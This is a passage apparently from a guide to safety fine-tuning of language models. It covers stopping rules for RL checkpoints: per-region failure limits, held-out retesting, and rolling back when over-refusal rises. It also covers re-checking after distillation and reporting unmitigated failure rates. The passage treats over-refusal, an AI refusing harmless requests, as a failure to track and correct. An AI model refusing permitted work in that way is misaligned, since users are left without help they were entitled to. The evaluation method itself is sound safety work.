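Training can stop when a checkpoint meets all three limits. The developer then tests that checkpoint again on prompts not used to choose it, because picking the best of many checkpoints favours those that scored well by chance. Requiring every region to pass needs no correction for the number of regions, because a single bad region is enough to block the model. However, the model is only likely to pass if its true failure rates are low. If ten regions each have a true failure rate of 1%, all ten pass only about 10% of the time, compared with about 98% of the time at 0.5%.

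If over-refusal or a previously good region gets worse at two checkpoints in a row, the developer should go back to the last good checkpoint and add more harmless or solved prompts before continuing. If the weak region hasn't improved and its groups are still silent, more RL steps are unlikely to help, and the developer should return to the third step. Good results midway through a run don't guarantee good results at the end, since one of Lee and colleagues' runs relapsed late.

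The developer should repeat the same three checks after every later training stage, including distillation and finetuning for other abilities. If a region still fails, the developer can filter that kind of request before it reaches the model or turn off the tools involved. The developer should also keep reporting the failure rate without these measures, so that people who use the model without them know about it.
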